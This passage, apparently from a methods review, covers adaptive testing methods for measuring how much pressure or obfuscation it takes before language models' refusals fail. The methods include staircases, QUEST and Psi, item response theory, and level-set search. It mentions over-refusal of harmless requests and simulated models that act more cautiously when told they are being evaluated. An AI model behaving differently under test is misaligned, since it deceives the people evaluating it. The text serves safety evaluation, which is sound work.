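Levitt runs two staircases together, one aimed at a low rate and the other at a high rate, and calculates the slope from the distance between them. Targets of 15.9% and 84.1% are a good compromise because they give about 70% of the maximum information on both the threshold and the slope of a normal curve. In a test with five listeners who judged whether a voice came from the left or the right, this pair estimated the curve's spread with an error variance of 16.7 per 100 trials, against 23.7 for a pair aimed at 29.3% and 70.7%. For refusals,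 the upper staircase works only if the curve's ceiling is above its target. A model that never refuses less than 20% of the time would send that staircase to the top of the scale.

Even well-placed trials can give a wrong slope if the tester fits the wrong kind of curve. *Sampling Plans for Fitting the Psychometric Function* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2005) found that when the fitted formula differed from the one that generated the data, every parameter except the threshold came out wrong. The tester also still needs separate trials for the floor and ceiling, because the simple staircase on the curve from 0 to 100% places only about 1% of the trials in a long run three or more levels from the threshold.

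A more practical drawback is that a staircase needs the verdict on each trial before it can set the next level, whereas a fixed grid does not. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, the slowest model, Claude Opus 4.8, took a median of 684 seconds per call. At that speed, a 15-trial staircase takes almost three hours. The study's revised plan replaced an adaptive staircase with a fixed grid.

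Running the staircases for many requests in parallel removes most of the delay. With 50 requests, the tester sends 50 queries at a time and finishes 15 trials per request in 15 rounds. Cornsweet introduced randomly mixed pairs of staircases because people notice the pattern of a single staircase and could produce plausible data with their eyes closed. A model that gets each trial in a new conversation can't notice the pattern, but a pair is still useful if one staircase starts at the bottom of the scale and the other at the top. Once they meet and keep crossing, the starting level no longer affects the results.

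The staircases may never meet if the failure rate rises and then falls, as it can under heavy obfuscation. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, describe how this happens in human depth perception. People see depth from the difference between their two eyes' images only if that difference is neither too small nor too large. Beyond the upper limit, a wrong answer makes the staircase increase the difference, which makes the next answer more likely to be wrong.

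In the invented obfuscation example from the previous section, the failure rate rises past 25% near level 2.3 and falls back below it near level 4.3. Suppose the tester uses a weighted rule with a 25% target, where downward steps are three times as large as upward ones. Between the two crossings, the staircase tends to move down towards 2.3. Above 4.3, the model mostly gives confused replies. If the tester scores these as refusals, each one raises the level, and a staircase that starts at the top, level 5, tends to stay there. A staircase that starts at the bottom would probably settle near 2.3. By comparing the two, the tester would notice that the failure rate falls at high levels. With only a single run from the top, the tester could easily conclude that the model's refusals never fail.

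## Bayesian adaptive methods: QUEST, Psi and their successors

Bayesian methods choose each level using all the replies so far, whereas a staircase uses at most the last few. The tester lists the psychometric curves that the model might have, gives each a probability, and revises those probabilities after every trial. This requires a computer and an assumption about the shape of the curve, but it lets the tester target any failure rate, estimate the slope and ceiling along with the threshold, and set the initial probabilities from tests of earlier models.

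### One trial, step by step

The procedure is a loop:

1. Give every candidate curve a prior, which is its probability before the first trial.
2. Choose a level.
3. Run one trial there and score the reply.
4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule. The result is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next trial.
5. Stop if the trials have run out or the posterior is narrow enough. Otherwise go back to step 2.

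Bayes' rule multiplies each curve's probability by the chance of the observed reply under that curve, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that the threshold for a request can only be 4, 6 or 8, that all three are equally likely at first, and that the curve runs from 0 to 100% with a slope of 1.2. The tester tries level 6 and the model refuses:

| Possible threshold | Prior | Chance of a refusal at level 6 | Prior × chance | Posterior |
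|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

A threshold of 4 is now improbable, because a model with that threshold would refuse at level 6 only 8% of the time.

The tester would have learned almost nothing from a trial at level 12. The failure rate there is above 99% on all three curves, and after the expected failure the probabilities would be 0.334, 0.334 and 0.332. A refusal would raise the probability of a threshold of 8 to 91%, but the chance of getting one is 0.3%.

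To compare levels before running a trial, most modern methods use entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities $w_i$ are:

$$H = -\sum_i w_i \log_2 w_i$$

Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability and largest when all candidates are equally likely. Three equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1.585 bits. A trial at level 6 lowers the entropy by 0.391 bits, to 1.194, whichever way the model answers. A trial at level 12 lowers it by 0.003 bits on average.

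### From QUEST to QUEST+

QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, estimates only the threshold and treats the slope as known. King-Smith and colleagues (1994) describe methods of this kind as running each trial at the threshold that is currently most likely. ZEST, a variant, uses the average of the possible thresholds, weighted by their probabilities. After the refusal in the example, QUEST would try level 8, and ZEST would try 7.1, or level 7 on a scale of whole levels.

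Treating the slope as known saves many trials. *Efficient Adaptive Sampling of the Psychometric Function by Maximizing Information Gain* reports that about 30 trials are enough to estimate a threshold, while estimating the slope with comparable accuracy takes about 500. But *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* points out that a wrong assumption about the slope can bias the threshold estimate.

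Psi, which Kontsevich and Tyler introduced in 1999, estimates the threshold and slope together and chooses the level with the lowest expected entropy. Barthelmé and Mamassian (2008), in *A flexible Bayesian method for adaptive measurement in psychophysics*, set out the calculation. For each level $x$, the computer first averages the failure rate over the candidate curves, weighting each by its probability, to get $\bar p(x)$. It then works out the posterior that would follow a failure, with entropy $H_F(x)$, and the posterior that would follow a refusal, with entropy $H_R(x)$. The expected entropy after a trial at $x$ is

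$$\bar p(x)\,H_F(x) + \big(1-\bar p(x)\big)\,H_R(x)$$

An equivalent formula makes it clearer why some levels are more informative than others. If $h(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, and $p_i(x)$ is the failure rate under curve $i$, the expected drop in entropy is

$$h\big(\bar p(x)\big) - \sum_i w_i\,h\big(p_i(x)\big)$$

The first term is large when the tester can't predict the reply, and the second is small when each curve predicts it confidently. A good level is therefore one where the candidate curves confidently predict different replies. After the refusal in the example, Psi would choose level 7, where the expected drop is 0.25 bits, compared with 0.23 bits at level 6 and 0.17 bits at level 8, which QUEST would choose.

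Psi plans only one trial ahead. Barthelmé and Mamassian note that planning all the remaining trials together would be ideal but is computationally intractable. Chopin and colleagues cite earlier work which found that planning one trial ahead was as good as planning two ahead, so Psi may lose little by this.

Psi chooses trials partly to reduce uncertainty about the slope, even when the tester only wants the threshold. Prins's psi-marginal method (2013) lets the tester choose which parameters to prioritize. In the Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method*, each parameter can be of primary interest, fixed, or a nuisance. The method estimates nuisance parameters only as far as this helps estimate the primary ones. When only the threshold is of primary interest, the computer adds up the probabilities of all curves with the same threshold, whatever their slope or ceiling, before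 calculating the entropy, so the entropy measures only uncertainty about the threshold.

Treating the ceiling as a nuisance parameter is safer than fixing it. In the example with three possible thresholds, suppose the first trial is at level 10 and the model refuses. If the tester has fixed the ceiling at 100%, the probability of a threshold of 8 rises from 33% to 90%. With a floor of 2% and a ceiling of 90%, it rises only to 45%, because about one trial in ten at that level ends in a refusal even if the threshold is 4. Leaving the ceiling open allows for both explanations of the refusal, a higher threshold or a ceiling below 100%.

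Barthelmé and Mamassian extend the approach to any quantity calculated from the curve, such as its width or the level at which it reaches a chosen rate. A tester who needs a safety limit could use this to directly target the level at which the curve reaches 5%.

*QUEST+* (Watson, 2017) generalised QUEST to estimate slope and lapse rate as well as thresholds, and to handle many other kinds of experiment. These include Thurstone's scaling by paired comparison, so a tester building a scale of pressure messages could also use QUEST+ to choose which ones people should compare. *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations* (Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye, 2022) notes that QUEST+ also allows more than two outcomes per trial. This suits refusals, because the tester doesn't have to score partial compliance or a confused reply as a yes or a no.

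### Networks trained in advance

After each trial, Psi and QUEST+ recalculate the expected posterior entropy for every candidate level. In *ALINE*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a neural network on simulated experiments in which the true parameters were known. The network takes in the levels and outcomes so far, proposes the next level and estimates the posterior. During training, its reward for each trial depended on how much the trial increased the probability it gave to the true parameters.

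On simulated psychometric curves, ALINE estimated the threshold and slope about as well as QUEST+ and psi-marginal did, and ran about ten times faster. When the aim was to estimate the floor and ceiling, ALINE chose levels at the extremes of the scale. It and psi-marginal did much better than QUEST+, which used its trials to learn the threshold and slope because these were easier to estimate. ALINE's speed is useful when a person is waiting for the next stimulus, but matters less in a refusal test, where the tester usually waits much longer for the model's reply than for the calculation.

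Huang and colleagues' ALINE needs retraining whenever the prior changes. Its successor IMBUE, from *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, accepts data from earlier participants as an extra input, and a filter discards any data that don't fit the current participant's answers. In simulations with 30 trials and data from five similar participants, IMBUE estimated the threshold and slope more accurately than QUEST+ and psi-marginal from the second trial on, though its advantage narrowed by the end. With data from five unrelated participants, it did about as well as those methods. The filter is less reliable in the first few trials, when earlier data help most.

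In a refusal test, earlier models could take the place of earlier participants. Training such a network makes sense for a laboratory that runs the same test on every new model. For a single study, it's simpler to put the earlier thresholds into an ordinary prior.

### Fixed levels and curves that turn down

In simulations published in July 2026, Chopin and colleagues compared six methods: fixed levels, ZEST, Psi, psi-marginal, psi-grid and psi-marg-grid. The last two are variants that adjust the range of candidate thresholds during the run. The simulated people judged which of two stimuli was closer. Their thresholds ranged from 5 to 1,960 seconds of arc, a unit of visual angle, and their slopes and lapse rates varied at random. Each method ran 2,000 times for each threshold, with 60, 90 or 120 trials. The Bayesian methods all began with a flat prior and 12 trials at preset levels.

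When the curve only rose, every Bayesian method had a median bias below 1%, compared with more than 3.5% for fixed levels. With 120 trials, psi-marginal was 3.6 times as precise as fixed levels and 1.6 times as precise as Psi, measured by the interquartile range of the estimates. With 60 trials, it was about as precise as Psi with 120.

If errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, being 3.6 times as precise is equivalent to running about 13 times as many trials. This is far more than the 3.9-fold gain calculated earlier for placing trials at the threshold instead of spreading them evenly over a 13-level scale. The difference probably arises because the nine fixed levels covered a 3,000-fold range of stimuli, so few trials fell near any one threshold. Chopin and colleagues acknowledge that a typical experiment would concentrate them more. They also fixed the lapse rate when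 fitting the curves, which added some bias to the fixed-level results. A tester with 13 ordered messages would probably see a smaller gain.

Other simulated people had curves that turned down, because of the upper limit on depth perception. For them, all six methods that assumed a rising curve had a median bias above 4,000%, so a typical estimate was more than 40 times the true threshold. Adding trials made little difference. Fixed levels failed too, so the main fault was the assumed curve rather than the choice of trials. Under that assumption, wrong answers at the top of the range count as evidence of a very high threshold.

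Heavy obfuscation could cause the same error in a refusal test. In the invented example of obfuscation, the failure rate peaks at level 3 and falls to 9% at level 5. Even with unlimited trials at each of the five levels, a fitted logistic curve running from 0 to 100% would reach 25% at about level 4.9, while the actual failure rate first passes 25% near level 2.3. The model would look much safer than it is.

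Chopin and colleagues then added a parameter for how fast the curve falls after its peak, which brought the median bias below 5% for all six methods. With 120 trials, the middle half of psi-marginal's estimates spanned 15.5% of the true threshold, about the same as for curves that only rise. When the true curve only rose, including the extra parameter did not make psi-marginal's estimates worse at 120 trials.

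At 60 trials, when the simulated person answered at random, psi-marginal wrongly reported a measurable threshold in about 4% of runs, compared with 0% when it assumed a rising curve. The same error occurred in more than 21% of runs with Psi and more than 56% with fixed levels. The equivalent error in a refusal test would be to report a threshold for a model whose refusals hold over the whole scale. It should be less common there, because such a model's refusals fail in perhaps 2% of trials, whereas a person guessing between two options is right half the time.

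Conditions in these simulations were favourable, since the simulated people followed the same formula that the methods used, including the way the curve fell. Nobody knows what formula describes the failure rate as a disguised request becomes unreadable. With three outcomes per trial, the tester may not need one. If $r(x)$ and $q(x)$ are again the chances that the model understands the request and then complies,

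$$P(\text{confused reply}) = 1-r(x), \quad P(\text{failure}) = r(x)\,q(x), \quad P(\text{refusal}) = r(x)\,\big(1-q(x)\big)$$

Heavier disguise should only make the model less likely to understand a request, and may well only make it more likely to comply with a request it does understand. The tester can then fit two simple curves instead of one with a peak. This works only if the judge can tell confused replies from refusals, which would be difficult if the model declines any garbled message as a precaution.

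### When the assumed shape is wrong

Audiffren and Bresciani (2022), in *Model Based or Model Free?*, tested a staircase, which Chopin and colleagues did not. They simulated runs of 50, 100 and 200 trials and compared Psi and QUEST+ with three methods that assume less about the curve: a staircase, a Gaussian process (a way of fitting very flexible curves) and Dichotomous Optimistic Search, or DOS, which assumes only that the curve rises and is reasonably smooth near the threshold. They also covered unusual curves: two of the four shapes they tested were not ordinary S-curves.

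The table gives averages over all four shapes for yes-or-no experiments, as percentages of the length of the scale:

| Method | Bias, 50 trials | Bias, 200 trials | Spread of estimates, 50 trials | Spread of estimates, 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 2.6% | 2.6% | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| DOS | 3.4% | 1.8% | 10.2% | 5.3% |
| Gaussian process | 8.7% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 5.8% |
| QUEST+ | 7.8% | 4.7% | 15.0% | 7.3% |
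| Psi | 11.8% | 11.9% | 8.0% | 2.9% |

With more trials, Psi's estimates varied less but did not get closer to the true threshold. On a scale from 0 to 12, its average bias after 200 trials would be about 1.4 levels, compared with 0.3 for the staircase. A tester who looked only at the agreement between repeated runs of Psi would be far too confident in the result. QUEST+ had a smaller bias, and Audiffren and Bresciani suggest that its extra parameters made it more robust.

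Psi's average is poor because it did badly on the unusual shapes, while on logistic curves it did about as well as DOS. One of the shapes it estimated poorly rises steeply at both ends of the scale and slowly in the middle. A tester could easily get such a curve by pooling requests that the model stops refusing near the bottom of the scale with requests that it refuses until nearly the top. This is another reason to run Bayesian methods on one request at a time.

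Chopin and colleagues found Bayesian methods much better than fixed levels, while Audiffren and Bresciani found them only about as good as a staircase, even when the Bayesian methods' assumptions were correct. These results are compatible if most of the gain comes from placing trials near the threshold, which a staircase also does. To estimate only a halfway threshold, a staircase is probably the better choice because it works for any rising curve. A Bayesian method is worth the extra effort when the tester wants a low target rate, has useful results from earlier models, or expects the curve to turn down.

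### QUEST+ with human observers

Simulated observers don't get tired or learn during a test, so Paire and colleagues tested QUEST+ with real people. Each participant judged either the size of a disk, the tilt of a pattern or the order in which two patterns appeared. They did the same task with three methods: 64 trials of QUEST+, 180 or 184 trials at fixed levels, and three interleaved staircases, which took 76 to 115 trials on average. The analysis covered 20 or 21 people per task.

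Average thresholds did not differ significantly between the methods in any task, but the methods agreed less consistently on individual people's thresholds. Thresholds from QUEST+ and from fixed levels correlated at 0.85 for size and 0.69 for tilt, but only 0.25 for timing, the hardest task. The low correlation for timing may not be due to QUEST+, because fixed levels and staircases also correlated at only 0.46 on that task. Similar averages don't show that 64 trials give a reliable threshold for one person, or for one request.

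The slopes were more worrying, because QUEST+ gave steeper curves than fixed levels in all three tasks. The average spread was 22% narrower for size, 28% for tilt and 37% for timing. Paire and colleagues suggest that 64 trials may be too few to estimate the slope, and cite earlier work on Psi that needed about 300.

This error is dangerous because it sets a safety limit too high. A spread 37% too narrow means a slope about 1.6 times too steep. In the worked example with a floor of 2% and a ceiling of 90%, a tester with the correct halfway threshold but this slope error would put the 5% level at 4.3 instead of 3.2. The true failure rate at level 4.3 is about 12%.

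### A protocol for refusals

The following protocol is a proposal, not a tested result, although its main parts have worked in simulations or with people.

The tester runs psi-marginal separately for each request, with the halfway threshold as the parameter of interest and the slope, floor and ceiling as nuisances. If the aim is a safety limit, the 5% level should replace the halfway threshold. Tanner, Hill and colleagues (2005) report that including nuisance parameters in the estimation reduces bias in the results.

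The ranges of candidate values should be wide. Paire and colleagues had to exclude three people from the size task because QUEST+ estimated their spread at the largest value allowed. For refusals, candidate ceilings should go down to 50% or lower, and candidate thresholds should extend past both ends of the scale so that the posterior can show that the threshold was not reached. Thresholds from −2 to 14 in half-level steps, eight slopes, five floors and eight ceilings make 10,560 curves, which an ordinary computer can handle. For obfuscation tests, the tester also adds a parameter for the fall or scores confused replies as a third outcome.

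The tester can base the prior on the thresholds of earlier models for the same request. About 70% of the probability could go near those values, with the other 30% spread evenly over the scale in case the new model is very different. A prior that gives the true threshold a low probability does limited harm, provided that probability is not zero. For example, if the prior favours 6 over a true value of 4 by 18 to 1, three failed refusals in a row at level 5 are enough to reverse the odds, because each multiplies the odds in favour of 4 by 3.3. No evidence can raise a probability of zero.

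The informed prior should be used only to choose levels. For the final estimate, the tester recalculates the posterior from all the replies with a flat prior. Otherwise, the old model's threshold would bias the new model's estimate towards it and hide the improvement or deterioration that the test is meant to detect.

Queries go out in batches of four, starting with levels 0, 4, 8 and 12. With 13 levels there are 1,820 possible batches, few enough to calculate the expected entropy of each and choose the batch with the lowest. Tanner and colleagues found that running trials in blocks did no harm to their own Bayesian method, provided there were enough trials. With the slow model mentioned earlier, 40 trials would take just under two hours in ten batches, compared with more than seven and a half hours one at a time.

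Every level has four wordings, and each batch uses each wording once, each time in a new conversation. The tester rotates the wordings so that none always appears at the higher levels. Ten trials per wording are too few to estimate a separate threshold for each, but enough to notice if one wording accounts for most of the failures. The tester also pairs every trial with a harmless counterpart of the request, in the same wording and at the same level, to separate sensitivity from criterion, which raises the total to 80 queries per request.

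Forty trials may be too few, which the tester can check beforehand by simulation. Rinderknecht, Lambercy and Gassert (2018), in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures*, point out that a method's accuracy can depend on the true threshold and slope, but many simulations try only one or a few values. They recommend covering the whole range the experimenter expects and recording how many estimates fall within a set tolerance. For refusals, the tester could require that 90% of the estimates fall within one level of the true threshold. Some of the simulated models should have curves that turn down or don't have the shape the method assumes, since those caused the largest errors in the published comparisons.

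Before relying on the results, the tester should also check a few requests at fixed levels, as Paire and colleagues did with people. Twenty trials at each of 13 levels take 260 queries per request, so this is practical for only a handful. If the two methods disagree, the tester should look first at the failure rates from the fixed levels, because they show whether the curve has the shape the Bayesian method assumed.

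## Many requests and several kinds of pressure at once

A psychometric function describes one request under one kind of pressure. At 40 trials per request, a set of 1,000 requests would take 40,000 queries, and each further kind of pressure would take another 40,000. A tester can reduce the number of queries by using each reply in more than one estimate. Item response theory uses a model's replies to some requests to predict its replies to the rest. Level-set estimation shares data across combinations of pressure, framing and obfuscation, assuming that similar combinations produce similar failure rates.

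### The request's difficulty in place of the level

When testers apply item response theory to refusals, the examination's candidates are models and its questions (the items) are requests. The two-parameter version gives each model an ability $\theta$, and each request $j$ a difficulty $\beta_j$ and a discrimination $\alpha_j$. The probability of a safety failure is

$$p_j(\theta) = F\big(\alpha_j(\beta_j - \theta)\big)$$

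with the same logistic function $F$ as before. This is the psychometric function with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%. The request's difficulty replaces the level, the model's ability replaces the threshold, and the discrimination replaces the slope. A model with an ability of 1 fails half the time on requests of difficulty 1, and more often on harder ones. (Studies of safety benchmarks usually write the formula for a safe reply, which reverses the sign inside the brackets.)

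The analyst estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations from many models' replies to many requests, often on a scale where ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A request counts as difficult if many models fail on it, whether because it is cleverly disguised or because developers never trained their models to refuse it. Discrimination measures how sharply a request separates weaker models from stronger ones, not how quickly any one model's refusals fail as pressure rises.

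One reply to request $j$ carries information

$$I_j(\theta) = \alpha_j^2\,p_j(1-p_j)$$

about the model's ability, which is the formula for a staircase trial with the discrimination in place of the slope. The best requests are those that the model should fail on about half the time, especially if their discrimination is high. A request with a discrimination of 2 is more informative than a perfectly matched request with a discrimination of 1, unless the predicted failure rate on it is below 7% or above 93%.

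Computerized adaptive testing uses this formula to choose requests one at a time. It starts from an ability estimate of 0, sends the most informative request, updates the estimate and repeats. Suppose the first request has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, and the prior for ability is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the model refuses, the most probable ability rises to about 0.5, and the next request has a difficulty near that value. Ten well-matched requests with a discrimination of 2 give a standard error of about 0.32, roughly a third of the standard deviation of ability across models.

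### What adaptive testing saves on safety benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the study that AISI presents, fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of eight benchmarks. Five contain harmful requests, and the others cover over-refusal, harm that depends on context, and truthfulness. The researchers sent each of 5,255 items once, at temperature zero, to up to 192 models. Discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark. Adding parameters for a floor and a ceiling hardly ever improved the fit, but one reply at temperature zero can't reveal a floor or a ceiling, so either may still matter for a single request.

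For the 134 models with complete scores, a single factor explained only 47% of the variation in ability across the benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though they can't clearly decide between two factors and three. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. Models that did well on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, also tended to do well on the similar SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89). Models that did well on either tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, where the right response is to answer (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). In signal detection terms, much of the difference between models on these benchmarks looks like a difference in criterion.

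The ten-item adaptive tests that saved 97% to 99% of queries covered HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and their rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks. Ten random items would save as many queries, but choosing items adaptively gave an 18% to 34% lower error in the estimated full score than random choice did. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of items, ten adaptive items are worth about 15 to 23 random ones. The advantage shrank in longer tests, and at 50 items random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

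*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* makes the same comparison on six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models on each. The researchers repeatedly set aside ten models, calibrated the items on the others, and checked how well a short test ranked the ten. The table shows the shortest adaptive test whose ranking correlated at 0.90 or more with the full benchmark's, and the correlation for a random test of the same length:

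| Benchmark | Items in full | Items in the adaptive test | Items saved | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 99.9% | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 96% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 95% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 78 | 94% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 80% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Not reached by 3,000 | – | 0.82 | 0.97 |

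Adaptive testing reduces the number of items needed by a factor of 5 to almost 1,000. Much of the largest reduction reflects redundancy in AIR-Bench, where 38 random items already gave a correlation of 0.93. The paper relates the benefit of adaptive choice to how much items differ in discrimination, which is how well they separate the models. If a few items discriminate far better than the rest, as in AIR-Bench, an adaptive test can select them, but if all items are about equally informative, choosing among them helps little. This explains only part of the pattern, because SimpleSafety has the most uniform items and still benefited, while random choice did just as well as adaptive choice on HarmBench, whose items vary more.

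On SafetyBench, random tests reached 0.90 with about 556 items, far fewer than adaptive tests needed. Setting aside ten models left only 19 to calibrate 11,435 items, which may have made the fitted discriminations unreliable, although 19 models were enough for WMDP.

Having only a few models to calibrate items on is a general problem. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the standard methods were developed for human testing, and that AI benchmark data often depart from those conditions. Human tests often have thousands of candidates. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and calibrated each half separately, the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other. Priors that discourage extreme values raised this to 68%. An adaptive test mostly selects items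 with high estimated discrimination, so it will tend to overstate its precision.

Ability estimates can also separate models whose raw scores are nearly identical. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models gave safe replies more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The highest estimates are much less certain than they look, because a score of 99.9% on 1,000 items means only one failure.

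The fitted curves also predict which requests a model of a given ability should fail on, so an unusual pattern of replies can reveal a model that behaves differently under test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated such models with system prompts that announced an evaluation and demanded maximum caution. When the caution applied only to some requests, checking the pattern detected at least 90% of the runs, with a false alarm rate of 10%. When it applied to every request, the replies resembled those of a more able model, and the check detected only 35%. Comparing the model's estimated ability with its earlier ability detected 84%. A threshold test has the same weakness as the pattern check, since uniform caution would only raise the threshold.

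### Searching for one model's boundary

A fixed set of requests can't measure a model that refuses nearly all of them. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) propose Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which searches for new requests that a given model refuses about half the time.

They first built a scale for harmful requests by drawing 500 random combinations, or items, from 875 requests and 397 ways of altering them, with at most three alterations per item. Nine open reference models with 4 to 72 billion parameters each received every item up to 40 times, for a total of up to 180,000 replies. They kept the 293 items that at least one reference model refused between 20% and 80% of the time, and fitted a simpler curve that gives every item the same discrimination. The repeats let them measure a failure rate for each model on each item, whereas the benchmark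 studies used a single reply.

A new model takes an adaptive test with these items. If its ability lies outside the range of the reference models, a search program tries further combinations and gives each the score

$$1 - 2\,|\hat p - 0.5|$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of refusals. The score is 1 for an item that the model refuses half the time and 0 for one that it always or never refuses. A jailbreak search would look for the highest failure rate instead. The reference models then answer the new items to place them on the existing scale, which takes another 18,000 replies for 50 items.

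Wang, Yu and Zhang tried this on five open models from other families, and three of them scored above the reference range of −0.76 to 1.05 on harmful requests. For Falcon-H1R-7B, the first adaptive test gave an ability of 4.91, and adding about 50 new items lowered it to 3.12. That correction raises Falcon's predicted failure rate from 2% to 11% on a request that the best reference model fails half the time. Falcon also did worst of the five on harmless requests that look harmful, so its high ability probably comes partly from a general tendency to refuse.

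The results for another model, phi-4, show that the stated errors are too small. Adding new items to the adaptive test gave an ability of 2.80 with a standard error of 0.048, while adding them to the full set of items gave 2.26 with a standard error of 0.026, a gap of about ten times the combined error. The standard errors are calculated as if the items' difficulties were known exactly. But leaving out one reference model typically moved the difficulties about three times as far as chance would under the fitted curve, and moved a few by more than 10 units. The order of the items barely changed, so rankings on this scale are more trustworthy than distances.

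### Ability scores and thresholds

After calibration, an ability score shows how a model handles a whole class of requests compared with other models, and it can reveal with little further work that a new version has become weaker. But it doesn't show how much pressure a user must apply before the model complies. Two models could both have an ability of 1.5 on plainly worded requests, even if one complies as soon as the user insists and the other still refuses after the user has insisted ten times.

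A developer can use a threshold to answer that question for one request. The threshold is expressed in levels the developer can read, and it doesn't depend on which other models the tester included. It gives no information about other requests. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation comes closer to a threshold than the benchmark studies do, because its items include disguised requests. But an item's difficulty reflects both the request and its disguise, so a mild request under heavy disguise might have the same difficulty as a blatant one in plain words.

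A tester could estimate both quantities together by adding the level of pressure, $x$, to the formula:

$$p_j(x) = F\big(\alpha(\beta_j + \lambda x - \theta)\big)$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the plain request, $\lambda$ is the difficulty that each level of pressure adds, and $\alpha$ is the same for every request. The halfway threshold for request $j$ is $(\theta - \beta_j)/\lambda$. For a model with ability $\theta = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, a request of difficulty −1 has a threshold of 6 and one of difficulty 0.5 has a threshold of 3. Trials on one request help to estimate the thresholds of all the others.

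The formula assumes that pressure adds the same difficulty to every request, which may be false. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem with translated prompts. Their statistical model has separate terms for a language model's general robustness, the hardness of the prompt and the difficulty of the language, plus a term for prompts that are unusually effective in a particular language. They applied it to 61 model configurations and ten languages. A similar term for each request could show which requests a given kind of pressure works unusually well on.

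### From a threshold to a boundary

When a tester varies pressure and obfuscation together, there is no longer a single threshold. A refusal that fails at pressure level 6 in plain words might fail at level 3 with half the words disguised. The failure rate $p(x)$ is now a surface over all combinations $x$ of the two levels, and the threshold is a contour line on that surface. The combinations on the safe side of the line form a level set (strictly, a sublevel set):

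$$L_t = \{x : p(x) \le t\}$$

where $t$ is the target failure rate. To estimate it, the tester has to decide for every combination whether the failure rate is above or below the target.

A Gaussian process classifier lets each trial count towards neighbouring combinations too. It writes the failure rate as $p(x) = \Phi(f(x))$, where $f$ is an unknown surface and $\Phi$, the inverse of the function $z$, turns its height into a probability. Before the first trial, the heights at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution in which nearby points are strongly correlated. A common choice for the correlation at distance $d$ is

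$$e^{-d^2/(2\ell^2)}$$

With a length scale $\ell$ of 2 levels, the correlation is 0.88 between points one level apart and 0.14 between points four levels apart. After each reply, the computer updates its estimate of $f$ everywhere, most strongly near the trial, and calculates a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every combination. The surface doesn't have to rise steadily, so it can fit a failure rate that peaks and then falls under heavy obfuscation.

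The straddle rule, which Bryan and colleagues proposed in 2005, chooses the next trial where this score is highest:

$$1.96\,\sigma(x) - |\mu(x) - \gamma|, \qquad \gamma = z(t)$$

The score is positive if the target lies within the 95% interval for $f(x)$, which means the tester can't yet tell which side of the boundary the combination is on. For a target of 50%, $\gamma$ is zero. A well-tested combination with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 then scores 0.49. A little-tested one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 0.96, so the tester picks it even though its predicted failure rate, 76%, is much further from the target.

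### Looking ahead

The straddle rule is based on how uncertain a point is, but doesn't account for how much a trial there would reveal about the rest of the surface. In *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) compared it with rules that do. They derived an exact formula for the probability that each other point is below the target, given a yes or no answer on any possible trial. A computer can therefore evaluate thousands of possible trials and usually choose one in under a second.

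A look-ahead rule needs a quantity to improve. If $\pi(x)$ is the current probability that $x$ belongs to the level set, one rule picks the trial with the largest expected drop in

$$\sum_x h\big(\pi(x)\big)$$

where $h$ is again the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome and the sum runs over points spread across the whole space. This is the principle behind Psi, applied to the position of a boundary instead of the parameters of a curve. Another rule picks the trial that should change the estimated size of the level set the most, in either direction. Letham and colleagues also tested local rules, which consider only how a trial would change the estimate at its own point.

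They simulated observers on problems with two, six and eight dimensions, repeating each run 280 times, and included a baseline that spread its trials evenly regardless of the answers. In two dimensions, every adaptive rule beat the baseline, and the straddle was among the best. In eight dimensions, the straddle and the local rules did substantially worse than the baseline. The two global rules described above did consistently well. Results were similar in simulations based on a real vision experiment, in which one of the researchers judged 1,000 patterns that varied in eight ways.

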